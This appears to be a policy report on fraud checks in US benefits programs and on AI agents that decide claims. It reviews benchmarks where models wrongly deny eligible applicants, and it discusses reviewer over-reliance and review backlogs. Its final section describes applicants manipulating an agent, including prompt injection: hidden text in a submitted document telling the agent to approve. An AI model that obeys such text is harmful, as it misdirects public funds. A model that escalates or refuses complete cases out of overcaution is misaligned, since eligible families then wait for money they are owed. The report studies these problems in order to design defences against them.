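If the aide's pay stubs never arrive, she may have lied about her hours, but she may also have lost the letter, or her employer may be slow to reply. When a state demands more proof, people who want to verify first expect mostly liars to drop out, while people who want to pay first expect to lose mostly eligible families, because those with the least time and help have the most trouble producing the proof.

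Caseloads should fall whether more checking stops fraud or turns away eligible people, so a falling caseload can't settle the argument. Arizona's SNAP caseload halved between June 2025 and April 2026, according to *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth 2026), and the reasons remain unsettled. Better evidence would show whether the people who left were eligible, how poor they were, and how much fraud the checks caught.

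### When a hurdle can help

*Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) gives the classic economic argument for making aid harder to get. A government can't see directly who needs help most, but it can see who will put up with an "ordeal," a requirement that is purely a burden on the applicant. In the paper's example, a payment is worth 100 units of well-being to one eligible person and 10 to another. If applying takes away 11 units, only the first person applies.

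The hurdle also lowers the two people's combined gain from 110 units to 89. It is worthwhile only if the government can do more than 21 units of good with the money it didn't pay the second person, for example by paying more to people in greater need.

Nichols and Zeckhauser say that such restrictions must burden impostors much more than the people the program is meant for. That may be true of a long queue, since a well-paid lawyer loses more pay by spending an hour in line than a home health aide does. It is probably false of a confusing form, which the lawyer can finish in minutes. In an appendix to *Who Is Screened Out?*, their study of disability benefits, Deshpande and Li show that the same economic model gives the opposite result if applying is harder for people with less ability.

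The condition also fails for organized fraud. Both people in the 100-unit example are eligible, so the hurdle sorts them by need, not honesty. A thief with 500 stolen names only has to learn the form once, and each further claim takes him very little effort.

A hurdle that sorts people well at first may stop doing so as it grows. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* reports a field experiment with a cash transfer program in Indonesia. Making people apply could improve the mix of recipients, but moving the application site farther away deterred rich and poor in roughly equal proportions. The researchers estimated that waits would have to triple, to nine hours or more, before the sorting detectably improved. American programs already require forms, proof and often an interview, so the relevant effect is that of adding one more requirement.

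### Who gives up

Deshpande and Li (2019) measured the effect of inconvenience alone by studying the closings of Social Security field offices, where staff help people file disability claims. They compared areas that had lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. After a closing, applications fell by 10 percent, but the number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16 percent.

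If the closings had mainly discouraged people with weak claims, awards would have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications. Suppose 1,000 people normally apply and half of them succeed. After a closing, 900 apply and 420 succeed, so applications fall by 10 percent and awards fall by 80, or 16 percent. Some of those 80 people may have applied anyway and been turned down because nobody helped them with the forms, which would hardly be better.

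According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, applications fell by 34 percent among people with medium-severity disabilities and by 17 percent among those with high-severity ones, but by less than 5 percent at either extreme of severity. They fell by 14 percent among high school dropouts and 5 percent among college graduates. Crowding at the remaining offices accounted for more than half of the decline, although the average wait there rose by only about five minutes and processing time by 3.4 days. Longer travel accounted for just 4 percent.

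Deshpande and Li estimated that the closings cost society 5.4 times what they saved the government. The result reverses if only people with severe disabilities count as deserving, so part of the dispute over hurdles is about whom a program should serve.

An experiment on SNAP gave results closer to what Nichols and Zeckhauser would expect. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo studied 30,000 elderly people who were probably eligible but not enrolled. Over nine months, 6 percent of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those told they probably qualified and 18 percent of those who were also offered help with applying. The people who enrolled because of the information or help had higher incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled without it.

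The ordinary application process had therefore kept out people who were somewhat less needy but still appeared to qualify, and offering help tripled enrollment. Someone who wants scarce money to go to the poorest might accept that, but someone who thinks the law entitles every eligible person to benefits would not.

A study of SNAP renewals in San Francisco comes closest to a clean test of the two predictions. Recipients had to complete an interview by the end of the month their benefits expired. The office assigned the first interview dates at random, so some households that missed theirs had weeks to reschedule and others had only days. Homonoff and Somerville (2021) point out in *Program Recertification Costs* that the date shouldn't matter if everyone who fails to renew is ineligible.

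Homonoff and Somerville found that later interview dates reduced successful renewals by 22 percent. The households that lost benefits as a result were as needy as the average recipient, and they lost an average of $600 over the following year. Most returned to the program quickly, but a quarter stayed off it for more than a year.

The San Francisco result is strong evidence against treating a missed interview as a sign that someone is ineligible. Everyone in the study had to have an interview, and the researchers varied only the time left to reschedule, so the result doesn't show that interviews are useless. An agent could apply this now by offering early interview dates and rebooking missed interviews the same day.

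### Indiana replaced its caseworkers

The two SNAP studies differ on whether hurdles deter the less needy, and an unfinished policy change in Indiana suggests why. In 2007 the state hired IBM to run its welfare services, and online forms and call centers replaced meetings with local caseworkers. Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* lists the new burdens, including zero tolerance for errors, a requirement to resubmit all eligibility documents, and long waits on the phone. The state halted the rollout in 2009, after it had reached two thirds of the counties, because the system was working so badly.

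In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) compared those counties with the rest, using records of nearly 3 million recipients linked to tax data. One year after the change, enrollment had fallen by 15 percent in SNAP, 24 percent in cash welfare for families and 4 percent in Medicaid. These estimates are valid only if the two groups of counties would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they had before the rollout.

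The people who failed to enroll were less needy than average, but those who lost benefits at renewal were needier, with lower past incomes, less education and more disability. Wu and Meyer attribute this to paperwork driving away both people who can get by without the benefit and people who can't complete the forms. The first group is common among new applicants, but most of them have gone by renewal, so added paperwork then mainly affects the second group. That would reconcile Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's findings on new applicants with Homonoff and Somerville's on renewals.

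Some of the people Indiana lost may have been ineligible, since the study measured enrollment and need, not whether each person qualified. It also can't separate the effect of stricter document rules from that of unanswered phones. But ineligibility probably doesn't explain most of the losses at renewal, because the poorest recipients are the most likely to qualify. Four years after Indiana abandoned the system, Medicaid enrollment was still 2 percent lower in the counties that had used it.

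To avoid repeating this, an agent should put most of its effort into renewals, where a person whose form is missing is more likely to need the money. It could fill in the information the state already has and ask the family only about changes.

### Three days on hold at Social Security

Unlike these hurdles, a check that the Social Security Administration tried in spring 2025 was designed to catch fraud. The agency introduced it after DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, warned of widespread fraud by phone. A DOGE engineer said that fraudsters made 40 percent of the calls to change bank details, but the agency's real figure was that 40 percent of direct deposit fraud was associated with phone calls, according to Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* (2025). Much of the fraud can involve phone calls even if nearly all callers are honest.

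On April 14 the agency began checking claims filed by phone for "patterns and anomalies" in the claimant's account. Anyone it flagged had to prove their identity in person, according to PLANADVISER's *Amid Some Confusion, Social Security Begins Use of New Anti-Fraud Measures*. Staff had to hold claims for up to three business days while the check ran.

Government Executive reported, citing an internal document, that the tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of more than 110,000 claims and that two had a high probability of being fraudulent. The Social Security Administration's *Strengthening Identity Assurance* (2025), a May 9 memo to the commissioner, reports instead that none of the flagged cases had a high probability of fraud. It also reports that the hold had reduced field offices' ability to process retirement claims on time by 25 percent.

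Even if both suspicious claims were fraudulent, the agency found one fraud for every 55,000 claims. If staff held every claim for the full three days, claimants waited a total of about 165,000 business days for each fraud found. A three-day delay matters less to most retirees than to a family without food, but the agency already had a backlog of more than 140,000 retirement claims over 60 days old.

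The agency dropped the hold in May and kept the check. The memo had proposed flagging only the most suspicious claims and sending a specialist unit any that were flagged after a decision. An agent could do the same, since other claimants don't have to wait for a check that runs in the background.

Defenders of the checks could reply that they may have deterred thieves from phoning, which a count of frauds caught would miss. Agency officials also pointed to separate checks on bank details. These flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers in about a month and saved an estimated $19.9 million, a spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025). Up to 72 percent of the people flagged didn't try again, which the spokesperson called a strong sign that many attempts were not legitimate.

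A strict check on changes to bank details is sensible, because such a change lets a thief redirect an existing benefit in one step. But the 72 percent could include honest people who gave up. Fortune (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had suggested the reverse test of stopping payments and listening for complaints, because "whoever screams is the one stealing." If officials treat both silence and complaint as signs of fraud, an honest person cannot clear herself of suspicion.

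### California's frozen claims

California shows how misleading silence can be. In December 2020 its unemployment agency, EDD, hired a consultant to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million pandemic claims. The agency froze the 1.1 million claims the consultant flagged, and more than half turned out to be legitimate.

At most about 45 percent of the flags were therefore correct, even if every claimant who never proved their identity was a thief. The consultant also wrongly flagged at least about 6 percent of the honest claims, slightly more than the 5 percent assumed for the hypothetical detector in the first section. Only 27 percent of that detector's flags were correct. The consultant's flags were correct more often because fraud was far more common during the pandemic.

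People had to prove their identity to get their money back. By February 18, about 409,000 had done so, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. Another 454,000 had never opened the email telling them to, 10,000 had started without finishing, and 71,000 had given up or failed. If EDD had treated everyone else as a fraudster that day, it would have been wrong about roughly 190,000 people, because 600,000 claims were eventually confirmed as legitimate.

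EDD estimated suspected fraud in the regular state program at $1.3 billion, including claims from people who had not confirmed their identity when asked. The Legislative Analyst's Office objected that many of these workers had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply, while others may have tried and failed to submit their documents. It suggested that the true figure might be as low as $100 million.

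The agency also disqualified 3.4 million claims during the pandemic, about one in four, because claimants hadn't answered requests for information, mostly identity documents. At the time, each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1 percent of callers reached anyone. Some of the missing documents were probably in that mail. About 200,000 of these claimants appealed, and judges overturned the decision 78 percent of the time. People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so judges would probably have overturned a smaller share of all 3.4 million, but that share would have to be very low for the policy to look like fraud prevention.

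The agency didn't tell legislators about most of these denials. It reported that it had found 705,000 claims ineligible, but left out denials for breaking procedural rules.

The same agency failed to run a much simpler check. The California State Auditor reported that the agency was unprepared to stop payments on fraudulent claims in prisoners' names, which the agency estimated at about $810 million. Comparing claims with a list of inmates would have required no action from the workers whose documents were still in the mail.

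### Ohio and Georgia dispute their flags

Record matching also has problems, as a dispute over SNAP showed in 2026. In May the USDA Office of Inspector General announced it had identified $13.3 million in "potential SNAP fraud" in Ohio. But the inspection behind the announcement, reported in the office's *Evaluation of Ohio’s Use of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2026), had only searched a year of records for anomalies, which "may or may not represent actual errors." The inspectors did not test whether any of the anomalies had led to a wrong payment.

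They found anomalies in about 17,000 of 917,000 households. The $13.3 million was less than half a percent of the benefits they examined.

| What looked wrong | Benefits in question |
|---|---|
| Benefit too large for the household | $8.85 million |
| Address outside Ohio | $4.04 million |
| Same Social Security number twice | $0.21 million |
| Match with a death record | $0.15 million |
| Implausible date of birth | $0.05 million |

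Two thirds of the money was in benefits that seemed too large for the household. Ohio officials said the file they had supplied might have left out some household members, and a family of four listed as three will look overpaid. The inspectors had checked the file's total benefits against federal figures, but that wouldn't reveal missing household members. In most of the other categories, they counted the whole household's benefit if one member's record looked odd, so a typing error in a baby's birth date could cause a family's entire food benefit to be counted as suspect.

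Ohio also said that its system creates a new record when someone's address changes, so one person can appear twice in a month. The inspectors couldn't confirm this, but they dropped other kinds of flags once they had an explanation. Some households appeared to contain no adults because the file excluded parents who weren't eligible themselves, and some people had negative incomes because they were self-employed and had lost money.

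The matching also exposed real faults. Ohio had let its subscription to the national list of deaths lapse for four months, and some flagged households received benefits for several months before the state cut them off. After reviewing cases, the state closed some and confirmed that other payments were valid. USDA's food agency accepted the inspectors' recommendations but wrote that Ohio's evidence suggested the sum in question "may be substantially lower."

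According to Raw Story's *Red states call out the Trump Administration for its foul food-stamp program* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico, the inspectors initially flagged a much higher amount in Ohio, $59.7 million, and state officials called 93 percent of the original claims routine administrative matters. In Georgia, an initial estimate of about $300 million shrank by roughly 95 percent after the state challenged the data. Both states have Republican leaders, so their dispute with the Trump administration was not simply partisan.

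That history is a reason to be cautious about larger totals. USDA (2026) says that comparing data from 29 state agencies with federal databases turned up at least $3 billion a year in potential fraud, waste and abuse. Its method may be better than the one used in Ohio, but nobody will know how much of the $3 billion is fraud until someone follows up the cases.

The same is true of the Ohio match in the aide's file. A caseworker there might settle it in one phone call, but the aide would find it hard to answer a letter asking her to prove that she isn't receiving benefits in Ohio.

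### Telling fraud from trouble with paperwork

Matching records distinguishes fraud from genuine need fairly well if someone follows up on the matches. So does an extra check when a recipient changes the bank account their benefits are paid into.

Identity checks can stop fraud, but they can also turn away eligible people. California sent about 40 percent of unemployment applications to staff, partly because it demanded such exact matches that a middle initial in place of a full middle name could hold up a claim. A thief copying from a stolen license would get the middle name right. An identity check works better if it depends on something the thief doesn't have, such as the applicant's face or phone, and if an applicant who fails it can quickly reach a person.

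Missed interviews, late renewal forms and unanswered letters mostly reflect how well people cope with paperwork. In Georgia, if a SNAP recipient misses one checkbox on a periodic report, the report is incomplete and the state's whole payment to that household counts as an error, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia had third highest SNAP payment error rate in country in 2024* (2025). An agent could notice the blank box and text the recipient that day, which would reduce the official error rate without asking for more proof.

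Pay stubs are harder to classify. A state has good reason to ask for them, because they can correct honest mistakes about income, which are the more common problem. But failing to send them is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose 2 percent of applicants are fraudsters, none of whom answers a letter asking for pay stubs, and 20 percent of honest applicants don't answer either. The chance that a silent applicant is a fraudster is then about 9 percent. If half the fraudsters reply with forged stubs, it falls to 5 percent. The agent in the previous section's original example would pay in both cases, because it pays any claim with less than a 24 percent chance of being bad.

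A family's silence may be better evidence that it has found work and no longer qualifies. An agency can test this by deliberately varying something unrelated to eligibility, as San Francisco did by accident. For example, it could have the agent phone a random half of the families who miss a deadline. If many of the families it phones then send their documents and qualify, the deadline has been cutting off eligible people, and the agency should phone the other half too.

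## When the agent should escalate a case, and what human review adds

Phoning families who miss a deadline helps only if the agent has noticed that something is missing. An agent that reads the old wage record in the aide's file and denies her on the spot has no reason to phone anyone. The agent has to identify which facts the rules require and check whether any are missing.

### How well models know the rules

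Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is the most current test of how well language models answer questions about SNAP. Each model answers 230 questions of the kind clients ask, and can search the web and ask follow-up questions. A second model plays the client, and a third grades the answer against a checklist that SNAP experts approved. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9 percent.

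Those scores come from version 1.1 of the test, and comparing them with scores from the first version, which Vals AI archived, would be misleading. Claude Fable 5 led the first version with 71.7 percent and scores 70.4 percent on the new one, while Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 62.1 to 68.1 percent without any change to the model. Newer models don't always score higher; Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores six points lower than Opus 5.

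The score is the share of checklist items that the answers satisfy, not the share of questions that a model gets entirely right. Each question has about seven items. If a model had an independent 77 percent chance of satisfying each item, it would satisfy all seven only 16 percent of the time. The true share is probably higher because mistakes tend to cluster. Some items are also advice that wouldn't affect a decision, such as a warning about card theft. In a trial, the grader agreed with experts on 81 percent of items. When they disagreed, the grader was usually the stricter one, so the scores may be slightly low.

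Models did worst on questions about denials and fraud, averaging about 41 percent, but the test has only nine of those. Their average of 55 percent on the 43 income questions is more worrying, because miscalculated income is a common cause of payment errors.

When the models could ask follow-up questions, their average score rose from 28 to 53 percent, while web search alone raised it only to 33 percent. Follow-up questions added less than eight points in the first version of the test, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how the test is built, but both results support having an agent ask questions before it answers.

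PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* is a harder test, in which models work out a household's taxes and benefits without tools. PolicyEngine compares their answers with those of its own calculator, whose output it describes as "not administrative truth." An agency has little reason to use a model that way, because ordinary code can do the arithmetic, as it does for energy aid at Promise.

Deciding a claim is also harder than answering a question, because a decision has to combine several rules and give a reason the family can dispute. Suppose a state requires pay stubs unless the employer won't cooperate, but requires them anyway if the worker can download them herself. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules like this, in which one exception overrides another. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law for certifying spacecraft.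 The researchers ran the other seven cases ten times each, and it was wrong all 70 times, always by rejecting an eligible applicant.

When told to check each exemption separately, the model made four wrongful refusals instead of seven, but it also made 20 wrongful approvals, and its accuracy dropped from 90 to 65 percent. By April most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model still had the same name. An agency that tested the model in March would have had out-of-date results a month later, so agencies need to repeat their tests even when the vendor announces no changes.

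Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that builds a rules engine, software that applies coded rules mechanically. The engine got all 225 of their test cases right, but the correct answers came from the same coded rules. The result shows that the engine is consistent, but not whether someone would code a real benefits law correctly.

A model can also reach the right decision for the wrong reason. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on applying policies, contracts, regulations and basketball trading rules. On average, 40 percent of the correct answers omitted or misstated some of the grounds they needed. In one example, a model correctly rejected a claim but cited a missed deadline that a waiver had excused. The valid reason was that the policy didn't cover the loss. A claimant given the model's reason could prove the waiver and still get no money.

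The 40 percent figure is probably too high, since the automatic labels missed about a fifth of the explanations that human reviewers considered complete. But the study also gives agencies a reason not to rely on one model to check another's reasons. Given a complete and an incomplete explanation, the best of 17 existing graders would rate the complete one higher only about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

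An agent's errors are often concentrated in a few topics. When Columbia University's DAPLab research group had agents prepare tax returns, Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was more than five times its average. A benefits agency that finds such a topic can send every case involving it to a caseworker and let the agent handle the rest.

### Unemployment claims with facts missing

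None of these scores measures whether a model will stop when it lacks the information to decide. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Colorado's labor department let the researchers use its guidance for adjudicators, the staff who decide unemployment claims.

Researchers wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law. In 56 percent of them, they left out one to four decisive facts so that the correct answer was "inconclusive." The others contained everything needed for a decision. In one scenario, an employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, and the worker quits within a week. Similar local jobs pay $32 to $38. Eligibility for benefits depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected. An adjudicator would want to know, among other things, whether the employer had cut everyone's pay.

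The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about documents, with the same statutes and guidance. With short instructions, they did well on the complete cases but recognized an average of only 15 percent of the inconclusive ones. Sonnet 4.5 recognized 8 percent. It declared the worker ineligible in 94 of the 139 inconclusive cases, even though none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

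The instructions probably contributed, because they asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that the model could decline to give one. The 15 percent is therefore a fair warning about what happens when a busy adjudicator types in an ordinary question, but the models can do better.

The fuller instructions told the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing and to name the missing facts. The models also had to check every deadline, threshold and legal requirement, and to assume nothing unstated.

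| | Inconclusive cases, short instructions | Inconclusive cases, fuller instructions | Complete cases, short instructions | Complete cases, fuller instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 44% | 84% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 | 15% | 65% | 90% | 88% |
| GPT 5.2 | 30% | 90% | 85% | 68% |

GPT 5.2 improved the most on inconclusive cases but became much worse at deciding complete ones, because the instructions made it more cautious even when it had all the facts. Sonnet 4.5 avoided this problem but still missed more than half of the gaps. The researchers also tried five well-known techniques for improving a model's reasoning, such as working step by step or debating with copies of itself. With added instructions to look for gaps, the techniques identified 84 to 96 percent of the inconclusive cases but got only 50 to 74 percent of the complete ones right.

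Afane and colleagues got a better result by dividing up the work. Their method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), first copies out the relevant passages of law without drawing any conclusion. Three agents then work in sequence:

1. The first turns the passages into a checklist of what the law requires.
2. The second compares each item with the facts. It either quotes the passage that satisfies the item or marks the item as unaddressed, and judges whether the gap could change the outcome.
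3. The third reviews both lists and can overrule the second.

SPEC decides the claim only if no critical gap remains. Otherwise it lists the facts that someone needs to find. It got 89 percent of both kinds of case right using Sonnet 4.5, which alone had recognized only 8 percent of the inconclusive cases. When the researchers merged the third agent's job into the second's, recognition of inconclusive cases fell to 70 percent. A separate check therefore helped considerably, even though the same model did it, but it takes more computing.

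Real claims are incomplete more often than the ones in the test. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which adjudicators sought more facts in 87 percent of claims, and they infer that SPEC's advantage would be even larger in practice. That is true against models with short instructions, but not against GPT 5.2 with the fuller ones. If 87 percent of claims were incomplete, GPT 5.2 would get about 87 percent of all claims right and SPEC 89 percent, compared with 80 and 89 percent in the test. The gap would narrow because GPT 5.2 does worse on complete claims, which would be rare. An agency that handles mostly complete cases, such as renewals where nothing has changed, would gain much more from SPEC.

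The experiment has other limits. The researchers created the gaps by deleting facts, but real files also contain vague statements and documents that only partly answer the question. SPEC accepts whatever the file states unless something else in the file contradicts it, so it can't catch someone who lies consistently. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may defer more sensibly, but an agency would have to test that on its own cases.

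### Four kinds of doubt

If an agent reports only that it is unsure, someone else has to work out what to do next. The agent can use the earlier price comparison to decide whether a doubtful claim is worth a review. It also has to identify whether it is unsure about the facts or about the rule, because an applicant can clear up a question about income by supplying a pay stub but can't settle what the state's rule means.

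The following scheme could work for SNAP. Existing law sets the ten days for documents and the overall deadlines of seven and 30 days. The other time limits are suggestions, and a state would need a rule change before it could pay ordinary applicants while questions remain open.

| Doubt | Who resolves it | By when | Payment meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | The applicant, with the agent's help | Agent asks the same day and allows at least ten days; a caseworker takes over by day 20 | Pay on the seven-day track; otherwise hold, or pay provisionally if the law allows |
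| Evidence conflicts | The applicant and the source of the record, then a caseworker | Agent asks both the same day; caseworker decides by day 20 | As above, and never deny because of the unconfirmed record |
| The rule is unclear | A policy specialist | Five working days | Pay the smallest amount that any reasonable reading allows |
| Fraud is suspected | A trained investigator | Two working days to confirm identity | Hold while identity is in doubt; otherwise treat as conflicting evidence |

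The agent should rarely escalate a case just because facts are missing. If adjudicators need more information in close to 87 percent of claims, escalating them all would leave the agent with little to do. The agent should first write to the aide, explain exactly which pay stubs it needs and why, and offer to contact her employer. It can also add the question to the interviewer's list. A caseworker needs to judge what the best available information is only if these attempts fail.

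Conflicting evidence needs human review sooner, because someone may have to decide whom to believe. The aide's old wage record is an easy case, since a date on a pay stub could settle it. Unemployment claims are often harder. If a worker says her boss fired her and the boss says she quit, more documents may not help, and an adjudicator has to talk to both of them. The agent can prepare for those conversations by setting the two accounts side by side and marking where they differ.

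When a rule is unclear, the state should resolve it, not the applicant. Suppose the aide's brother cooks with the family on weekends and eats alone during the week. The agent has all the facts, but the rule doesn't make clear whether he belongs to the household. Asking the aide for another signed statement would only delay her case. A policy specialist should answer the question once, and the agent can then apply the answer to every similar family. If the aide would get $400 a month under one reading and $520 under the other, she is owed at least $400 either way.

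Suspected fraud covers two different situations. If 30 applications list the same bank account, someone may be using stolen names, and money paid while an investigator checks could be lost for good. An honest applicant caught up in it needs a quick way to prove who she is, which is why the table allows only two days. If a real, identified applicant is suspected of hiding a second job, the state can ask her and the employer about it, as it would with any other conflict. An investigator can consider later whether she meant to deceive anyone, a judgment that federal unemployment rules already leave to staff.

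On the seven-day track, all of these limits have to shrink, and a caseworker should see the file the same day.

### What reviewers add

Escalation assumes that the person who receives the case will do better than the agent. The best evidence on this in benefits work is an experiment reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The researchers based the questions on common errors in official quality-control data, and at least two quality-control auditors checked each answer (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, *SNAP_scenarios*).

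A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could control how many were correct.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Good suggestions helped a great deal, but the caseworkers often rejected correct ones. With the best chatbots, they would have scored at least 20 points higher by accepting every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau," and it begins when the chatbot is about 80 percent accurate. The real chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, answered 85 percent of the questions correctly.

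On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds. Suppose a caseworker would spot 75 percent of the agent's wrongful denials if she judged the cases herself. If seeing the agent's answer first has the same effect, she would spot only 25 percent. Human review would then lose most of its benefit, although by the earlier calculation a one-week review would still shorten the average wait.

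Hard questions are the ones an agent would most often escalate, and the control group answered only 22 percent of them correctly, about the same as guessing. That figure is low partly because the researchers defined hard questions as those the control group did badly on, but even with perfect suggestions, caseworkers reached only 65 percent. Escalating a hard question about the rules to whichever caseworker is free may therefore add very little, which is another reason to send it to a specialist.

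The trial may understate what a state's own reviewers could do. Nonprofit caseworkers help clients with a dozen or more programs, while state eligibility workers handle fewer and get more training on SNAP. The participants also took a multiple-choice test, were asked not to look anything up, and had no client to question, whereas a real reviewer can phone the employer. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report that such tools help newer staff most. Those staff may also be the least able to tell when the tool is wrong.

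Studies outside benefits find that people defer to AI in much the same way. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people's accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent after they discussed questions with a language model, but the model alone scored 75 percent. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw a model's wrong answer without sources or an explanation agreed with it 78 percent of the time. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so that rate is higher than it would be in ordinary work. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more were less accurate when it was wrong, and that some participants seemed to agree with it regardless.

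Telling reviewers to be careful is therefore unlikely to be enough. An agency could show the reviewer the facts and the unanswered checklist items first, and reveal the agent's proposed decision only after she has recorded her own. That would take longer, so it makes most sense for proposed denials. The agency could also let a reviewer change a proposed denial to a payment alone, but require a colleague's agreement to change a proposed approval to a denial. People in the trial often overruled correct suggestions, and requiring a colleague's agreement would protect eligible families when that happens.

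The reviewer also needs the whole file. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace broad themes in a case but failed to identify the notes relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. A benefits agent's summary may likewise omit a letter that would have changed the reviewer's decision.

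### When the review queue fills up

Escalating a case can help a family only if a reviewer gets to it. Missouri required SNAP applicants to phone for their interviews, but its call centers were short of staff, and so many applicants failed to get through that nearly half of all denials were procedural. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge ruled that the state had violated due process.

*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses the court records to model what went wrong. One center had about 52 staff and received about 2,900 calls a day. At 22 minutes a call over a nine-hour day, the staff could answer fewer than 1,300. Callers who got through had waited nearly two hours on average. The researchers estimate that only about 620 of the daily calls came from people newly seeking benefits. Most of the rest came from people who had hung up and tried again, still had something to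 sort out, or were due to renew.

Standard formulas for staffing call centers assume that people who hang up don't call back, but people who need food money do. Under the standard formula, this center would need 125 staff to keep the average wait under a minute, but Daw and colleagues calculate that it would need 194. They had to infer how often people redial because the records didn't track it, so the exact number is uncertain.

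The same thing can happen to an agent's escalations. Suppose a state gets 1,000 applications a week, and its reviewers have 200 hours a week for escalated cases, which take an hour each. If the agent escalates 200 cases a week, the reviewers can just about keep up. If it escalates a larger number, *a*, the backlog after *t* weeks is (*a* − 200)*t* cases, and a new case waits (*a* − 200)*t*/200 weeks.

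| Cases escalated per week | Backlog after eight weeks | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | Little or none |
| 220 | 160 | 6 days |
| 300 | 800 | 4 weeks |
| 400 | 1,600 | 8 weeks |

If the agent escalates 300 cases a week, the review queue will be so long after about two months that a case escalated on day 3 will miss the 30-day deadline. Every eligible family in the queue will get its money late, even if the agent has made no wrong decisions.

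Repeat calls make the backlog grow faster. If each waiting family phones once a week and takes six minutes of a reviewer's time, 300 escalations a week produce a backlog of about 1,140 cases after eight weeks instead of 800. The calls then take 114 of the reviewers' 200 weekly hours. That leaves time for only 86 cases a week, so a new case waits at least 13 weeks instead of four.

A small change in how cautious the agent is can start a backlog of reviews. GPT 5.2's accuracy on complete cases fell by 17 points with the fuller instructions. If half of the 1,000 weekly applications are complete and the whole drop comes from needless escalations, reviewers get 85 extra cases a week. Someone testing the agent might be pleased with how rarely it decides without enough facts, and not notice the backlog until families start missing their deadlines.

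Daw and colleagues find that speeding up the work has the same proportional effect on waiting as hiring more people. They estimate that Missouri could get waits below two minutes by cutting the length of calls by 75 percent with no new staff, or by 50 percent with 50 more staff. An agent that gathers the documents and lists the open questions might cut an hour's review to 30 minutes, which would double the number of cases reviewers can handle. But if the average review falls to three minutes, the reviewers are probably just approving whatever the agent proposes.

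The order of the queue also affects how long people wait. Reviewers who take the oldest file first may spend an hour on a complicated self-employment case while the aide waits for someone to make a five-minute call to Ohio. Moving short calls to the front would help her and barely delay anyone else, as long as the agency reserves some hours each day for long cases so they still meet their deadlines.

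## How applicants can manipulate the agent, and what defends against it

While the aide waits for someone to call Ohio, she can keep adding documents to her file, such as a letter about her children going hungry, a pay stub or a note from her employer. The agent will read all of them. Most people who send such documents are telling the truth, but a dishonest applicant can also use them to push the agent toward a payment she isn't owed.

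### Which tactics are fraud

| Tactic | Lawful version | Dishonest version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | Describing real hardship | Inventing an eviction |
| Documents | Sending a genuine pay stub, however badly scanned | Sending a forged or altered one |
| Prompt injection | None, if deliberate | Hiding text in a document that tells the agent to approve |
| Answers tuned to the rules | Claiming every deduction she qualifies for | Changing an answer without changing the facts |

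Prompt injection manipulates the software rather than anyone's judgment of the evidence. If an eligible applicant tried it, the payment might not count as fraudulent, because she was owed the money, but she would still have tampered with the decision. An applicant might also submit injected text without knowing it, for example if a paid helper had put it in a template.

Tuned answers are the hardest to classify as honest or dishonest. Suppose the aide's brother learns that sharing groceries and meals makes him part of her household. If he starts buying and cooking his own food, she can truthfully report the change. She would be lying to get a larger benefit if she reported it while they still shared meals, but the agent would receive the same answer in both cases.

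To defend against manipulation, a state can keep its fraud indicators confidential. It can't hide the eligibility rules, because they are public law and honest people need them to claim what they are owed.

### Hardship stories under fixed rules

Sad stories sway even people who have been told to ignore them. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether language models react the same way. They wrote nine cases, none about benefits, in which fixed rules gave one right answer: three loan applications, three emergency triage decisions and three grade appeals.

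In one case, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the rule requires 680. The researchers added either a vivid account of danger and insecure housing or a neutral passage of about the same length, on a subject such as a botanical garden. Both versions should have been denied. In a third version, the researchers raised the score to 700, which should have changed the answer.

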